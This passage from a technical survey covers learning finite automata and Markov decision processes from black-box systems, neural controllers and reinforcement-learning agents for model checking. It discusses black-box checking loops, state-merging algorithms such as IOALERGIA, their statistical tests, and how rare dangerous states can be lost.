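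Waga then tested whether the learned machines were useful without the loop. He model checked four new formulas on ten machines that FalCAuN had learned while checking a different set of formulas. The machines predicted 34 violations, but when Waga ran the 34 input sequences on the transmission model, only 5 violated the formula. All five came from the simplest formula, that the speed stays below 90, and every prediction for the other three was wrong.

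The predictions had some use, since the runs came close to violating the formulas, with an average margin of 1.1 to 4.2 units of speed depending on the formula. But a search that concentrates on one property produces a machine that is most accurate near violations of that property. An engineer who wants to check a new property should put the old machine back into the loop and replay whatever it predicts.

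### Neural controllers

There is less evidence on neural controllers. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested classifier networks and left controllers in a closed loop to future work. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that analyse systems with continuous signals, would be a natural place for such tests. In its falsification category, participants search for inputs that violate given STL formulas. The organisers then check that the submitted inputs do violate them, much as in step 3 of the loop.

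Khandait, Formica and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report*, describe two benchmarks with neural controllers, and FalCAuN was among the participating tools. In one of them, a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet. The input is a reference position between 1 and 3. Whenever the magnet is further from the reference than

0.005 + 0.03 · |reference|,

it must return to within that distance in at most two time units and stay there for one more. At a reference of 2, the permitted distance is 0.065. In the other, a recurrent network controls a steam condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five of 35 seconds. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, and Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover the two later rounds.

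Both requirements suit a robustness-guided search because they limit a continuous quantity, but a learned automaton can help more with the condenser benchmark than with the magnet benchmark. One version of the magnet benchmark allows exactly three constant reference values per run. If the mapper offers ten values, there are only 1,000 possible words, and an engineer can run them all. The difficulty lies in the values between the ten, which the learned automaton doesn't cover. One version of the condenser benchmark has 20 constant segments, so even two values give about a million words, and predicting which ones are worth running becomes useful.

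The condenser's requirement applies only after 30 seconds, so the property automaton has to count steps before it can check anything, which makes the combined machine larger.

Another participant, ARIsTEO, uses a loop much like black-box checking, but with a simple numerical model instead of an automaton. It fits the model to recorded runs, searches it for a violation and replays the result on the original system. If the violation is spurious, it refits the model. ARIsTEO needs no finite alphabets, but it has to search its model by testing, whereas a model checker covers every input sequence of a finite hypothesis. A third participant, ATheNA, lets engineers add their own measure of progress. For the magnet, its developers studied the magnet model and set the search to favor a low reference position at 20 seconds. Such hints can make a search much easier, but an engineer with only a black-box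 network may have nothing to base them on.

The competition's main task is to find violations, so it mostly tests the black-box checking results that are certain anyway. It provides much less evidence about how far an engineer can trust the loop when it reports that a neural controller satisfies its requirement.

### Checking a stronger property first

Each equivalence test in the loop can require thousands of runs, while model checking a small hypothesis requires none. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) adds a model-checking step before the equivalence test. If the hypothesis satisfies the property, the method checks it against a stronger property that it is more likely to violate.

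The method produces stronger properties by rewriting the formula. It can replace "p or q" with "p and q", or "p holds at some point in the next ten steps" with "p holds at some point in the next five". It can also extend "p holds for the next two steps" to ten steps. Any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. (The preprint's correctness theorem states this implication the wrong way round.)

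If the hypothesis violates the stronger property, the method runs the violating sequence on the system. If the system doesn't violate the property, the learner has a counterexample to the hypothesis from a single run. If the system does violate it, that is acceptable, because the system isn't required to satisfy the stronger property. The method then drops that formula and tries others, and it falls back on the equivalence test if none of them yields a counterexample.

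Shijubo and colleagues built this into FalCAuN and compared the new version with the original on the same transmission model, again without a neural network. They ran each version 50 times on five formulas.

| Formula | Average time, original | Average time, strengthened | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 min | 19.3 min | 28% |
| 2 | 78.7 min | 54.9 min | 30% |
| 3 | 17.4 min | 16.4 min | 5% |
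| 4 | 7.5 min | 2.5 min | 66% |
| 5 | 5.2 min | 4.9 min | 5% |

For the second formula, the number of runs that reached the four-hour limit also fell from 13 to 5. The two 5% reductions are too small to count as evidence. On the third formula, for example, the times had a standard deviation of about 19 minutes in one version and 26 in the other, so a one-minute difference could easily be chance.

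The method helps only if the hypothesis already contains behaviour that violates a stronger formula. The one-state hypothesis for the 21-level tank predicts that the temperature never reaches 39.5 degrees, and changing the formula's time limits or logical connectives doesn't alter that prediction. Changing the threshold, which Shijubo and colleagues suggest as future work, might help if the mapper also distinguishes the lower temperatures.

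### When the outputs are random

Replaying an input sequence once shows whether it causes a crash only if the system always responds to the same inputs in the same way. If a simulator samples its predictions at random, the same inputs may cause a crash in one run and not in the next. The useful measure is then the highest crash probability that any way of choosing the inputs can produce.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) extends the loop to this case with a method called ProbBBC. It learns an MDP by queries, using the algorithm of Tappler and colleagues. A probabilistic model checker then computes a strategy (a rule that chooses each input from what has happened so far) and the probability that it leads to the event in question. The strategy is the best one for the learned MDP, and ProbBBC must then check whether it works equally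 well on the system.

This is harder than replaying a fixed sequence, because the strategy depends on the current state, which can't be observed in a black box. ProbBBC therefore runs the learned MDP alongside the system and uses the MDP's current state to follow the strategy. Since the MDP is deterministic in the sense defined earlier, each observed output determines its next state. If the system produces an output that is impossible in the MDP, the MDP is wrong and learning resumes at once.

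Otherwise ProbBBC runs the strategy many times and uses a statistical test to compare the observed frequency with the predicted probability. Shijubo and colleagues used 5,000 runs in most experiments. By the formula given above for the sampling method, this estimates the probability to within 0.02 with about 96% confidence. If the prediction is wrong, ProbBBC looks for a short trace after which the system's output frequencies differ from those of the MDP, and passes it to the learner. If the prediction seems right, it tests the MDP with random inputs before accepting it.

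As before, one verdict is better supported than the other. If a strategy causes a crash in about half of the runs, the worst-case crash probability is at least about one half, with a known statistical error. The claim that no other strategy is worse depends on the learned MDP. Shijubo and colleagues prove that, in the long run, this MDP becomes correct with probability 1 if the system is a finite deterministic MDP and the random tests keep reaching every part of it. The theorem doesn't give the error after any particular number of tests.

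The experiments tested ProbBBC on simulated systems whose true maximum probabilities could be computed. The 24 properties concerned a slot machine, two network protocols with random crashes, robots on a grid and a protocol for reaching agreement by coin tosses. The rival method, ProbBlackReach, learns from recorded traces that it collects mainly by following its best strategy so far. Each method could take between 1.2 million and 15 million steps, depending on the system.

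ProbBBC's average over 20 runs reached at least 97.5% of the true maximum on all 24 properties, while ProbBlackReach's fell short of that level on 11. The largest difference was on the bigger grid, where the best possible strategy has a 0.671 probability of bringing the robot to its goal within 13 steps. ProbBBC's strategies averaged 0.672, slightly above the maximum because of sampling error, and ProbBlackReach's averaged 0.068. ProbBlackReach concentrated on its current best strategy, so it often failed to explore the routes that a better one would need.

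ProbBBC and ProbBlackReach performed almost equally well on the two network protocols, the experiments closest to a search for safety violations. ProbBlackReach, the greedy method, often found a reasonable strategy faster. An engineer with a slow simulator might therefore start with ProbBlackReach, then use ProbBBC to check whether a worse case exists.

None of these systems was a neural network, and a neural simulator may not meet the method's main assumption. For example, a simulator may sample the next temperature and feed it back as its own input. If a coarse mapper maps both 31 and 38 degrees to "middle", the output no longer determines the next state, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

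## Learning stochastic automata from recorded trajectories

An engineer often has only recordings of a system and cannot choose new inputs. If the system's outputs are random, the recordings show how often each output followed each input, and a learner has to find a small MDP that explains these frequencies. ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, learns probabilistic automata without inputs, and IOALERGIA extends it to systems with inputs. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) runs a later variant, AALERGIA, on simplified traces of recurrent networks.

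### Merging a tree of traces

These algorithms use state merging. They put all the traces into one tree and then join nodes that seem to represent the same state. IOALERGIA works as follows.

1. Build a prefix tree, in which traces that begin the same way share a path. Label each node with its output, and count how often each input and output followed it.
2. Colour the root red and its children blue. Red nodes will be states of the final automaton, and blue nodes are candidates.
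3. Take the first blue node in a fixed order and compare it with the red nodes, using the compatibility test described below.
4. If it is compatible with a red node, merge the two. The transition that led to the blue node now leads to the red one, and the blue node's subtree is folded into the red node's by adding the counts. If no red node is compatible, colour the blue node red.
5. Colour the remaining children of red nodes blue and return to step 3. Stop when there are no blue nodes left.
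6. In each state, divide the count for each input and output by the total for that input. The results are the transition probabilities.

The faulty coffee machine from the first section shows how this works. Suppose that after the first coin and its "beep", users pressed the button 50 times and got 41 coffees and 9 resets. Others inserted a second coin, heard another "beep", then pressed the button 20 times and got 15 coffees and 5 resets. The first "beep" node can't merge with the root, whose label is "init", so it becomes red. The second "beep" node has the same label as the first and a similar coffee frequency (0.75 against 0.82), so the two merge. The merged node has 56 coffees in 70 attempts, which gives the correct probability of 0.8.

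### The compatibility test

Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, their frequencies are close for every input and output, and the children they reach by the same input and output are, recursively, compatible.

The second condition uses a test based on Hoeffding's inequality:

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/ε))

Here n₁ is the number of times the input occurs at the first node in the traces, and f₁ is the number of those times the output followed. The numbers n₂ and f₂ are the same counts for the second node. The left side is the difference between the two observed frequencies, and the right side is the largest difference the test allows. This bound shrinks as the counts grow. The parameter ε, between 0 and 1, is a significance level and is unrelated to the error ε in a PAC guarantee.

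Suppose heating set off an alarm 120 times out of 400 at one node and 30 times out of 60 at another. The frequencies are 0.30 and 0.50, so they differ by 0.20. With ε = 0.05, the bound is

(0.050 + 0.129) · 1.358 ≈ 0.243,

and the nodes merge. If the second node had 200 alarms in 400 attempts, its frequency would still be 0.50, but the bound would fall to about 0.136 and the nodes would stay apart. With 400 observations at the first node, the second needs at least 106 before the test can detect a difference of 0.20.

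The merged state has 150 alarms in 460 attempts, a probability of about 0.33. If the second node's true probability is 0.50, this estimate is about a third too low for that node.

### How a dangerous state disappears

With less data, the test can miss even the largest possible difference. Suppose a simulator never crashed in 400 observations at a common node, but crashed both times at a node that the traces reached only twice. The crash frequencies differ by 1, but the bound is about 1.03, so the nodes merge, and the merged state has a crash probability of 2/402, or 0.5%. If the rare state always leads to a crash, a strategy that steers into it will crash the system every time. A model checker searching for the worst strategy in the learned MDP won't find this one, because the merge removed the dangerous state.

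If one of the nodes has no data at all for an input, the test always passes. IOALERGIA therefore treats missing evidence as agreement.

The problem gets worse further down the tree, where each step divides the data among more branches. In the tank that cools by 7 degrees, distinguishing 22 from 23 degrees takes at least 18 inputs. If the recorded inputs were random, only one trace in 262,144 would follow a particular sequence of that length. Even if the final outputs always differ, the test needs eight such traces from each node, so the recordings would have to pass through each node about two million times.

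Merging nodes doesn't give later tests more data, because IOALERGIA takes the counts for every test from the original tree, where they are plain frequencies of independent runs. A state that the traces reach often, but by many different routes, may therefore look rare at each of its nodes in the tree.

### What the parameter does

The parameter ε limits the probability that the test wrongly separates two nodes that represent the same state. For a single comparison, this probability is below 2ε (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2026, *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*). A smaller ε raises the bound, so more nodes merge and the automaton gets smaller. In the alarm example, lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound from 0.243 to 0.349. An ε above about 0.165 would keep the nodes separate.

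A strict significance level ε protects only against superfluous states. For a safety analysis, wrongly merging states is worse, because it can hide a danger, while a superfluous state mostly adds computing time. Engineers should still limit how far they raise ε, because every extra state leaves less data for estimating the probabilities of the others.

In AALERGIA, the parameter has the opposite effect. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, give its bound as

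√(6ε ln n₁ / n₁) + √(6ε ln n₂ / n₂),

which grows with ε. Anyone who copies a setting from one program to another should check which formula it uses.

To choose ε, IOALERGIA tries several values and scores each resulting model A by the Bayesian information criterion,

log P_A(S) − ½ |A| log N,

where P_A(S) is the probability that the model gives to the data, |A| is its number of parameters and N is the number of symbols in the data. The second term penalises large models. The developers of IOALERGIA tested it on simulated slot machines with up to 1,727 states. For the smallest machine, with 1.28 million symbols, every ε from 0.002 to 0.125 gave the same best model. For the largest, with 5 million symbols, the range was 0.00006 to 0.004, so the customary 0.05 would have been a poor choice.

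The search for the best ε assumes that the score rises to a single peak and then falls. Wang and colleagues found that the score can fluctuate, so the search may stop at the wrong value. They propose a genetic algorithm that evolves the set of merges directly and needs no ε. An engineer who keeps IOALERGIA can run it with a wide range of ε values and check whether the result for the property of interest is the same each time.

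### What convergence promises

*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* shows that as the number of traces given to IOALERGIA grows without limit, the learned MDP's structure becomes equivalent to the true MDP's, and its transition probabilities approach the true values. The maximum and minimum probabilities of any property in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing properties of runs, then also converge to the true ones with probability 1.

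The result requires the source to be a finite, deterministic labelled MDP, the runs to be independent, and whatever chose the inputs to keep trying every input. A trained policy rarely does. For example, it may always brake near an obstacle and never accelerate. Recordings from early in training, when the policy still acts partly at random, are more useful.

The length of a run must also be independent of what happens in it. Simulated episodes often violate this requirement because they end at a crash. The engineer can repair such recordings by repeating the crash output until the run reaches a length chosen in advance.

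The parameter ε has to shrink as the data grow, because more data mean more comparisons and so more chances of wrongly separating states. In experiments with IOALERGIA, Tappler and colleagues set ε to 10,000/N, which is about 0.003 for 3.1 million symbols.

An engineer can't determine from convergence in the limit how many traces are enough. With 2 million symbols, IOALERGIA recovered all 1,727 states of the largest slot machine, but most of these states were easy to recognise because the outputs showed all three reels and the number of spins. Tappler and colleagues also gave it 3.1 million symbols from a robot in a small grid world, where the outputs showed only the terrain, and it found 21 of the 35 states.

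### Guarantees for a finite sample

Baumgartner and Verwer prove a PAC guarantee for a version of ALERGIA, but only for systems without inputs. The user must know an upper bound on the number of states, as well as the smallest gap between any two states in the probability of some continuation. Without a minimum gap, no amount of data can rule out false merges, since two states could always differ by slightly less than the test can detect.

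To learn the distribution over words to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the algorithm must read at least

(8n²|Σ|²/ε²) · ln(2n²|Σ|²/δ)

words at a time, where n is the number of states and |Σ| is the number of symbols, including one that marks the end of a word. (In this formula, ε is an error again.) With three states, three symbols, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 524,000 words, and with 21 states it is about 38 million. A second condition, which depends on the gap between states, can push the number higher.

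The guarantee also leaves out rare states, meaning those that a random word visits with probability below ε/(4n|Σ|), which is one in 360 in the three-state example. The automaton could therefore lack a crash state that one run in a thousand reaches, and the theorem would still hold. A smaller ε lowers this threshold, but the number of words needed grows with 1/ε².

The same algorithm can read traces as a stream, which is useful when a neural simulator can produce more of them than fit in memory. After each batch, it undoes all its merges and tries them again with the new data, so it can correct earlier mistakes. Streaming reduced memory use on one test problem from 3.1 gigabytes to 123 megabytes, and accuracy across all the problems was close to that of the version that loads every trace. Much of the saving comes from ignoring branches until enough traces have reached them, so this version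 also loses rare behaviour first.

For systems with inputs, it is not even settled whether such guarantees exist. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) cites a recent research agenda that lists PAC guarantees for learning quantitative systems as an open challenge.

### Sharper tests

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size and any distribution, but its bound is wide. A chi-squared test is usually more sensitive. It compares the observed counts with those expected if both nodes had the same probabilities. For 120 alarms out of 400 and 30 out of 60, the statistic is about 9.5, well above the threshold of 3.84 for a significance level of 0.05, so the test separates the nodes that the Hoeffding test merged. About 22 observations at the second node would have been enough, compared with 106 for the Hoeffding test.

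However, the chi-squared test relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, by a common rule of thumb below five. Most nodes deep in a prefix tree fall below that. The test also makes more false separations, about one in 20 at this level, and comparing two subtrees can involve hundreds of tests. The chi-squared test suits small alphabets and long recordings that visit each node often. The related likelihood-ratio test checks whether merging two whole subtrees makes the data significantly less probable. It pools evidence that the Hoeffding test examines one output at a time.

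### Merging the best-supported pairs first

The order of merges also matters, because an early mistake affects every later merge. IOALERGIA accepts the first merge that passes the test. Evidence-driven state merging instead scores every possible merge, based on how many comparisons the two subtrees have passed, and carries out the highest-scoring one. Nodes with large, matching subtrees therefore merge before nodes for which the traces contain almost no data.

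*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) makes a similar argument for learners that see only a restricted set of inputs. Most states in the tree then remain indistinguishable, and merging any states that can be merged is unreliable. Its algorithm chooses the merge that removes the most states while keeping the automaton deterministic.

von Berg and Aichernig make it easy to try such variations. Their extension of AALpy contains one general red-blue algorithm, to which the user adds a compatibility test and a scoring function, often in a few lines of code. They compare several variants on a faulty version of their car alarm. When somebody closes the door of a locked car, the system fails to notice in 10% of cases. The data were 200 traces with random inputs and 10 to 20 steps each, and ε was 0.05.

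| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| IOALERGIA | One state too few |
| IOALERGIA, tests on merged counts | No improvement |
| IOALERGIA with evidence scores | Closer to the true structure, but still confuses some lock and door positions |
| Evidence scores and merged counts | One mistake: the faulty armed state is merged with the working one |
| IOALERGIA with knowledge of lock and door positions | The same single mistake |
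| Deterministic learner that treats rare outputs as noise | The correct model of an alarm without the fault |

Even the best variants lost the distinction that matters most to an engineer looking for the fault. Their models still contain the failure as a random event, but give less information about how to reproduce it. This happened because they had too little data. In about 3,000 steps with random inputs, somebody closes the door of a locked car roughly 375 times, so the fault occurs fewer than 40 times, spread over many branches of the tree. All the probabilistic variants find the correct structure given enough data.

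The last row shows a risk of cleaning data. The deterministic learner worked as designed, yet any check of its model for the fault would find nothing.

Knowledge of the system helped as much as the better scoring. The fifth variant used the fact that an odd number of lock commands leaves the car locked, and did not merge nodes whose lock or door positions differed. With a neural simulator, an engineer could use known physical quantities in the same way, for example by forbidding merges between nodes where the vehicle is in different gears.

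### When the output does not reveal the state

All these variants assume that the source is a deterministic labelled MDP. Its developers also tested IOALERGIA on a source that violates this assumption, a version of their slot machine in which the second reel had two kinds of bar that look identical but affect the other reels differently. IOALERGIA mixed the two kinds together. With bars on the first two reels, the best achievable chance of a third bar on the next spin was 0.30, but in the learned models it was between 0.03 and 0.07. The models were much more accurate on the overall chances of winning a prize, so checking only those would not have exposed the error.

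For such sources, Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)*, adapt a classic method for models with hidden states. The engineer chooses the number of states and starts with random transition probabilities. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. For every trace and every time step, use the current model to compute the probability that the system was in each state.
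2. Use these probabilities as fractional counts. The new probability of moving from s to s′ with output o on input a is the expected number of such moves, divided by the expected number of times that a was the input in s.

Each round makes the data at least as probable as before, and the algorithm stops when the improvement becomes negligible. Since it never has to determine which state a trace was in, two states may have the same outputs.

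Baum-Welch can also do well with little data. Bacci and colleagues generated 1,000 traces of ten steps from a small grid world. IOALERGIA's model had ten states and could not produce some of the traces in a separate test set. The Baum-Welch model had nine states and gave the test traces an average log-likelihood of −4.99, compared with −4.26 for the true model.

If the current model gives an event zero probability, Baum-Welch keeps it at zero in every later model, even if the event appears in new data. An engineer who starts from a model learned by IOALERGIA should therefore first give every transition a small positive probability, because Baum-Welch cannot add the transitions that model lacks. Baum-Welch was also orders of magnitude slower than IOALERGIA, and with too many states it fitted the training data too closely. It is a sensible choice when hidden states are likely, there are few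 recordings and a small model is enough.

### Learning an MDP by queries

If the simulator is still available, the learner can run it to fill gaps in the recordings. The algorithm of Tappler and colleagues, which ProbBBC also uses, is a version of L\* whose table cells contain output counts. It compares rows with the Hoeffding test and a stricter rule. Once two corresponding cells both have enough data, the rule separates their rows if an output has appeared in only one of the cells. In the example above, this rule would have kept the crash state separate if the learner had visited that state often enough.

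When rows are compared statistically, a row may be compatible with two others that differ from each other, which can't happen in exact L\*. The learner assigns it to the one with more data and keeps sampling. It normally stops only when nearly all rows, for instance 99%, match exactly one state.

The algorithm also handles missing data differently from IOALERGIA. If an input has been observed too few times in some state, its transition in the hypothesis leads to a special state called "chaos". The learner then runs more tests on the rarely observed sequences until chaos is no longer reachable. To look for new behaviour, it steers the system towards a randomly chosen state of the hypothesis and mixes in random inputs.

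Tappler and colleagues ran their algorithm and IOALERGIA on the grid world with 35 states. Bacci and colleagues later added an active version of Baum-Welch, which favours inputs that it has rarely tried in the states the system is probably in. The last three rows give the highest probability of the robot reaching its goal under any strategy.

| | True model | L\* for MDPs | IOALERGIA | Active Baum-Welch |
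|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | – | 391,530 | 387,746 | 1,200 |
| States | 35 | 35 | 21 | 19 |
| Goal within 11 steps | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.231 | 0.978 |
| Within 14 steps, avoiding grass | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.158 | 0.466 |
| Within 16 steps, avoiding sand | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.180 | 0.806 |

The query-based learner was clearly the most accurate. Baum-Welch came close with a tiny fraction of the data, though its errors reached 0.18 and included both overestimates and underestimates. IOALERGIA did poorly partly because of its recordings, which used random inputs and averaged eight outputs, compared with about 20 for Baum-Welch. Few of them can have reached a goal that may be 11 steps away. An engineer who can influence how a system is logged should first ask for long runs, then consider which algorithm to use.

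A learned model can have the right number of states and still be wrong. On a slot machine with 109 states, the query-based learner found all 109 after 4.8 million outputs, but some transitions probably still led to the wrong state. After 24 million outputs, the model still had 109 states, but its probabilities were much more accurate.

Queries don't guarantee that the learner finds rare events either. One test system was a protocol in which two processes toss coins to reach an agreement. Under the worst possible scheduling, the probability that they finish with different results is 0.107. In the models from both the query-based learner and IOALERGIA, this probability was exactly 0, so a model checker would have proved that the processes never disagree. Disagreement usually takes a long run, with a probability of only 0.0017 within the first 40 steps, and the learners' tests were much shorter.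 The chaos state can't prevent this error, because once a cell has enough data, the learner treats any output it hasn't seen as impossible.

### Simulating instead of learning

If a simulator runs quickly, the engineer can also use statistical model checking, which skips the automaton, simulates many runs and counts how often the property fails. Wang and colleagues compared it with learning on benchmark systems, two real systems and random models, and concluded that learning may be less effective in the same amount of time. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* points out that simulation needs a rule for choosing the inputs, so it can't by itself find the worst case over all rules. Simulation also has difficulty with properties that have no time limit, since every run is finite. A learned MDP can supply a strategy to test by simulation, as in ProbBBC.

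With recordings alone, no such test is possible, and a favourable result depends entirely on the model. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) makes this dependence explicit in a method tried on the logs of a water treatment system. If the learned model violates the property, the method uses a statistical test to limit the chance that the counterexample is spurious. If the model satisfies the property, the method returns the model as a "proof obligation", which experts still have to check against the system.

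## Automata learned from reinforcement learning agents and their environments

Many recorded trajectories come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy, also called an agent, improves by trial and error to earn more reward. A trajectory alternates between observations and actions. A learner can use it to model the environment by treating actions as inputs and observations as outputs, or to model the policy by swapping the two.

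An engineer can use an environment model to predict what would happen under other policies, and a policy model to check the network's behaviour or replace the network. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy shapes the distribution of states the agent encounters, so the data for both kinds of model depend on the agent.

### Clustering a continuous environment

CASTLE, the method of Tappler and colleagues mentioned in the first section, learns an MDP of an environment with real-valued observations. Such values almost never repeat. In the experiments no observation occurred twice, so applying IOALERGIA directly to the trajectories would have meant 210,000 to 560,000 states. CASTLE first replaces each observation with a cluster number:

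1. Reduce the number of variables. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the combinations of variables that best predict the agent's next action. Alternatively, an engineer proposes features by hand and keeps them if small decision trees can predict the actions from them about as well as from the full observation.
2. Rescale the data and group them with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each observation to the nearest one.
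3. Label the start of each run "init" and its end "goal" or "bad". Running out of time counts as "bad".
4. Run IOALERGIA on the resulting traces, with ε = 0.005.

A model checker then computes the policy most likely to reach "goal" in the learned MDP. CASTLE runs this policy in the environment for 50 episodes, adds the new trajectories to the old ones and learns the MDP again.

When the policy runs, the environment may move to a cluster that the MDP does not predict, so CASTLE keeps up to four candidate MDP states, each with a weight. After each action, it favours the possible next states whose cluster centres are close to the actual observation. It then draws the next action at random, in proportion to the weights of the candidates for which the policy prescribes it. Updating the candidates this way ignores the MDP's transition probabilities. The policy that acts in the environment therefore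 differs from the one the model checker analysed, and its success is only indirect evidence that the MDP's probabilities are right.

### Results on four control tasks

Tappler and colleagues tested CASTLE on four standard tasks. The agent has to swing a two-link pendulum up to a target height within 100 steps in Acrobot, land a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, drive up a steep hill within 200 steps in Mountain Car, and balance a pole for at least 195 steps in Cartpole. These environments are ordinary simulation programs without neural networks. CASTLE could also be applied to a neural simulator, because it needs only trajectories, a way to run new episodes, and a finite set of actions.

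Each task started with 2,500 demonstrations by a trained neural agent. The results are averages over five experiments.

| Task | Features | States in final MDP | Reward of best policy | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | By hand | 472 | −113 | 42% |
| Acrobot | LDA | 482 | −156 | 4% |
| Lunar Lander | By hand | 1,122 | 213 | 81% |
| Lunar Lander | LDA | 1,100 | 103 | 35% |
| Mountain Car | All variables | 363 | −136 | 42% |
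| Cartpole | All variables | 213 | 195 | 88% |

The choice of features had a large effect. With hand-made features, the Lunar Lander policy earned more reward than two of the three neural agents it was compared with. With LDA, it landed less than half as often. Neither version crashed, and in the failures the researchers inspected, the craft hovered near the landing site. In Acrobot, raising the limit to 130 steps increased the success rates to 82% and 35%.

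The text gives 1,250 further episodes per refinement iteration, but that is the total for 25 iterations of 50 episodes, and Cartpole used only 750. The 42% success rate for Mountain Car also conflicts with the reward of −136. Each step subtracts one point, so if 58% of the runs had used all 200 steps, the successful runs would have averaged only about 48 steps, while the neural agent needed about 110. The percentage may refer to a stricter goal, since the text describes the task as easily completed.

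Lunar Lander has 512 clusters in the 2023 paper but 1,024 in Muškardin's thesis. The larger number is probably right, because the thesis refers to clusters numbered as high as 970. With 1,024 clusters, the MDP would have barely more than one state per cluster, so IOALERGIA would have distinguished few states by the history before the current observation. The other models have between 1.4 and 1.9 states per cluster.

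Tappler and colleagues judge that CASTLE needs an amount of data comparable to deep reinforcement learning. For Mountain Car, CASTLE used about 490,000 steps, while the neural agent had trained for a million. But that agent also supplied CASTLE's demonstrations, so an engineer without a trained agent would have to add the agent's training steps to CASTLE's total.

### Where the sampling policy never goes

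A model can be good enough for planning and still be wrong about states that the plan avoids. Suppose an agent controls the original heated tank and always cools it at 40 degrees. The traces then contain no heating step at 40 degrees, so the learned MDP has no transition for one. A model checker run on this MDP will report that no policy can set off the alarm, although a single heating step at 40 degrees always sets it off.

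CASTLE's extra episodes reduce this problem mainly along the routes to the goal, because CASTLE collects them with a policy meant to reach it. An engineer who wants the worst-case crash probability could instead collect traces with a policy computed to reach "bad".

The choice of variables can also introduce bias. LDA keeps what predicts the agent's actions and may discard a variable that the agent ignores. If a landing agent ignores its fuel level, the clusters may not separate a full tank from an empty one. The MDP then can't show that ignoring fuel is dangerous, even though an analyst would want to find that kind of mistake.

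*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) learns MDPs from an agent's traces during training and uses them to build a shield, which blocks actions that are too risky according to the model. During exploration, the method treats an untried action as harmless and assumes that it leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can still try it. The final shield treats untried actions as safety violations.

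An engineer analysing a learned MDP could compute the crash probability twice, first assuming that untried actions are harmless and then that they are violations. For the tank, the highest alarm probability is 0 under the first assumption and 1 under the second, so the answer depends entirely on missing data. A small difference would be more reassuring, but the comparison doesn't measure errors in the clusters or in the estimated probabilities.

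### Steering two agents into the same situation

An environment model can also help test agents. In 2024, Tappler and colleagues published an extended version of CASTLE with a form of differential testing. Differential testing normally gives two programs the same input and compares their outputs. The extended version brings two agents into the same cluster and compares how often they fail from there. A single agent's failure rate is hard to judge because even the best agent can't avoid failing in some situations.

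Muškardin's thesis describes the procedure. It first looks for clusters in which the choice of action matters. One of the agents provides a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the future reward after taking action a in state s. The importance of a state is

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

and a cluster's importance is the sum over all visits to it in 1,000 episodes. For each of the ten most important clusters, CASTLE refines its MDP with that cluster as the goal and computes a policy that leads there. This policy controls each test until it reaches the cluster, and then one of the two agents takes over. If the policy never gets there, the test is inconclusive.

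The MDP only guides testing, and every failure occurs in the real environment program. A poor model therefore leads to more inconclusive tests but not to false failures.

Muškardin compared agents trained with two common algorithms, DQN and PPO. The agents seemed equally good in ordinary evaluations, with average rewards of 280 and 283 in Lunar Lander and a perfect 200 for both in Cartpole. The tests showed significant differences in eight of the ten Lunar Lander clusters, where the PPO agent failed more often, and in six of the ten Cartpole clusters, where the DQN agent failed more often.

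The number of significant clusters may be too high, because the procedure tests for a difference at the 5% level after each run and stops as soon as it finds one, up to a maximum of 8,000 runs. Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm, so even with only ten evenly spaced tests, two equally good agents would appear to differ about 19% of the time. But if the agents were equally good, eight differences would all favour the same agent less than 1% of the time, so the Lunar Lander result is probably not just an artefact of repeated testing.

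The failure rates also depend on how the agents enter a cluster. For Lunar Lander the clusters came from LDA, so two states in one cluster may differ in a variable that LDA discarded. The steering policy might therefore leave the agent with a speed or angle that it would never have reached on its own. Muškardin checked that the agents visit the chosen clusters without steering, which makes the tests more realistic but doesn't rule out such differences.

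An engineer can also find difficult situations without learning an automaton. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a depth-first search to find a sequence of actions that completes the task. The search backtracks whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and tests start from the points on the successful route where it had to backtrack. The case study used the video game Super Mario Bros.

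If the environment is random, the search has to repeat each action. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 0.9. The formula covers one outcome of one action. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repetitions reveal all of them only about 30% of the time. This search suits an engineer who wants a set of hard tests for one agent. CASTLE takes more preparation, but its MDP can lead to any chosen cluster and can react when the environment behaves unexpectedly on the way.

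### Extracting a controller from a recurrent policy

LEXPOP, which Hudák and colleagues used to obtain the four-state controller in the first section, builds a model of the policy. It trains a recurrent network in a simulator of a known model, records about a million steps of the network's behaviour and learns a finite-state controller from these records. A model checker then computes the controller's exact value in the known model.

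The controller imitates a slightly altered version of the network. During training, the network could choose actions that were not allowed in the current state, and the simulator replaced them with random ones. For the recordings, Hudák and colleagues removed disallowed actions from the network's options. This made the extraction more stable but slightly reduced performance.

One of their two methods for extracting the controller is a variant of ALERGIA that uses the more sensitive chi-squared test. The test makes the controllers slightly larger and slower to verify.

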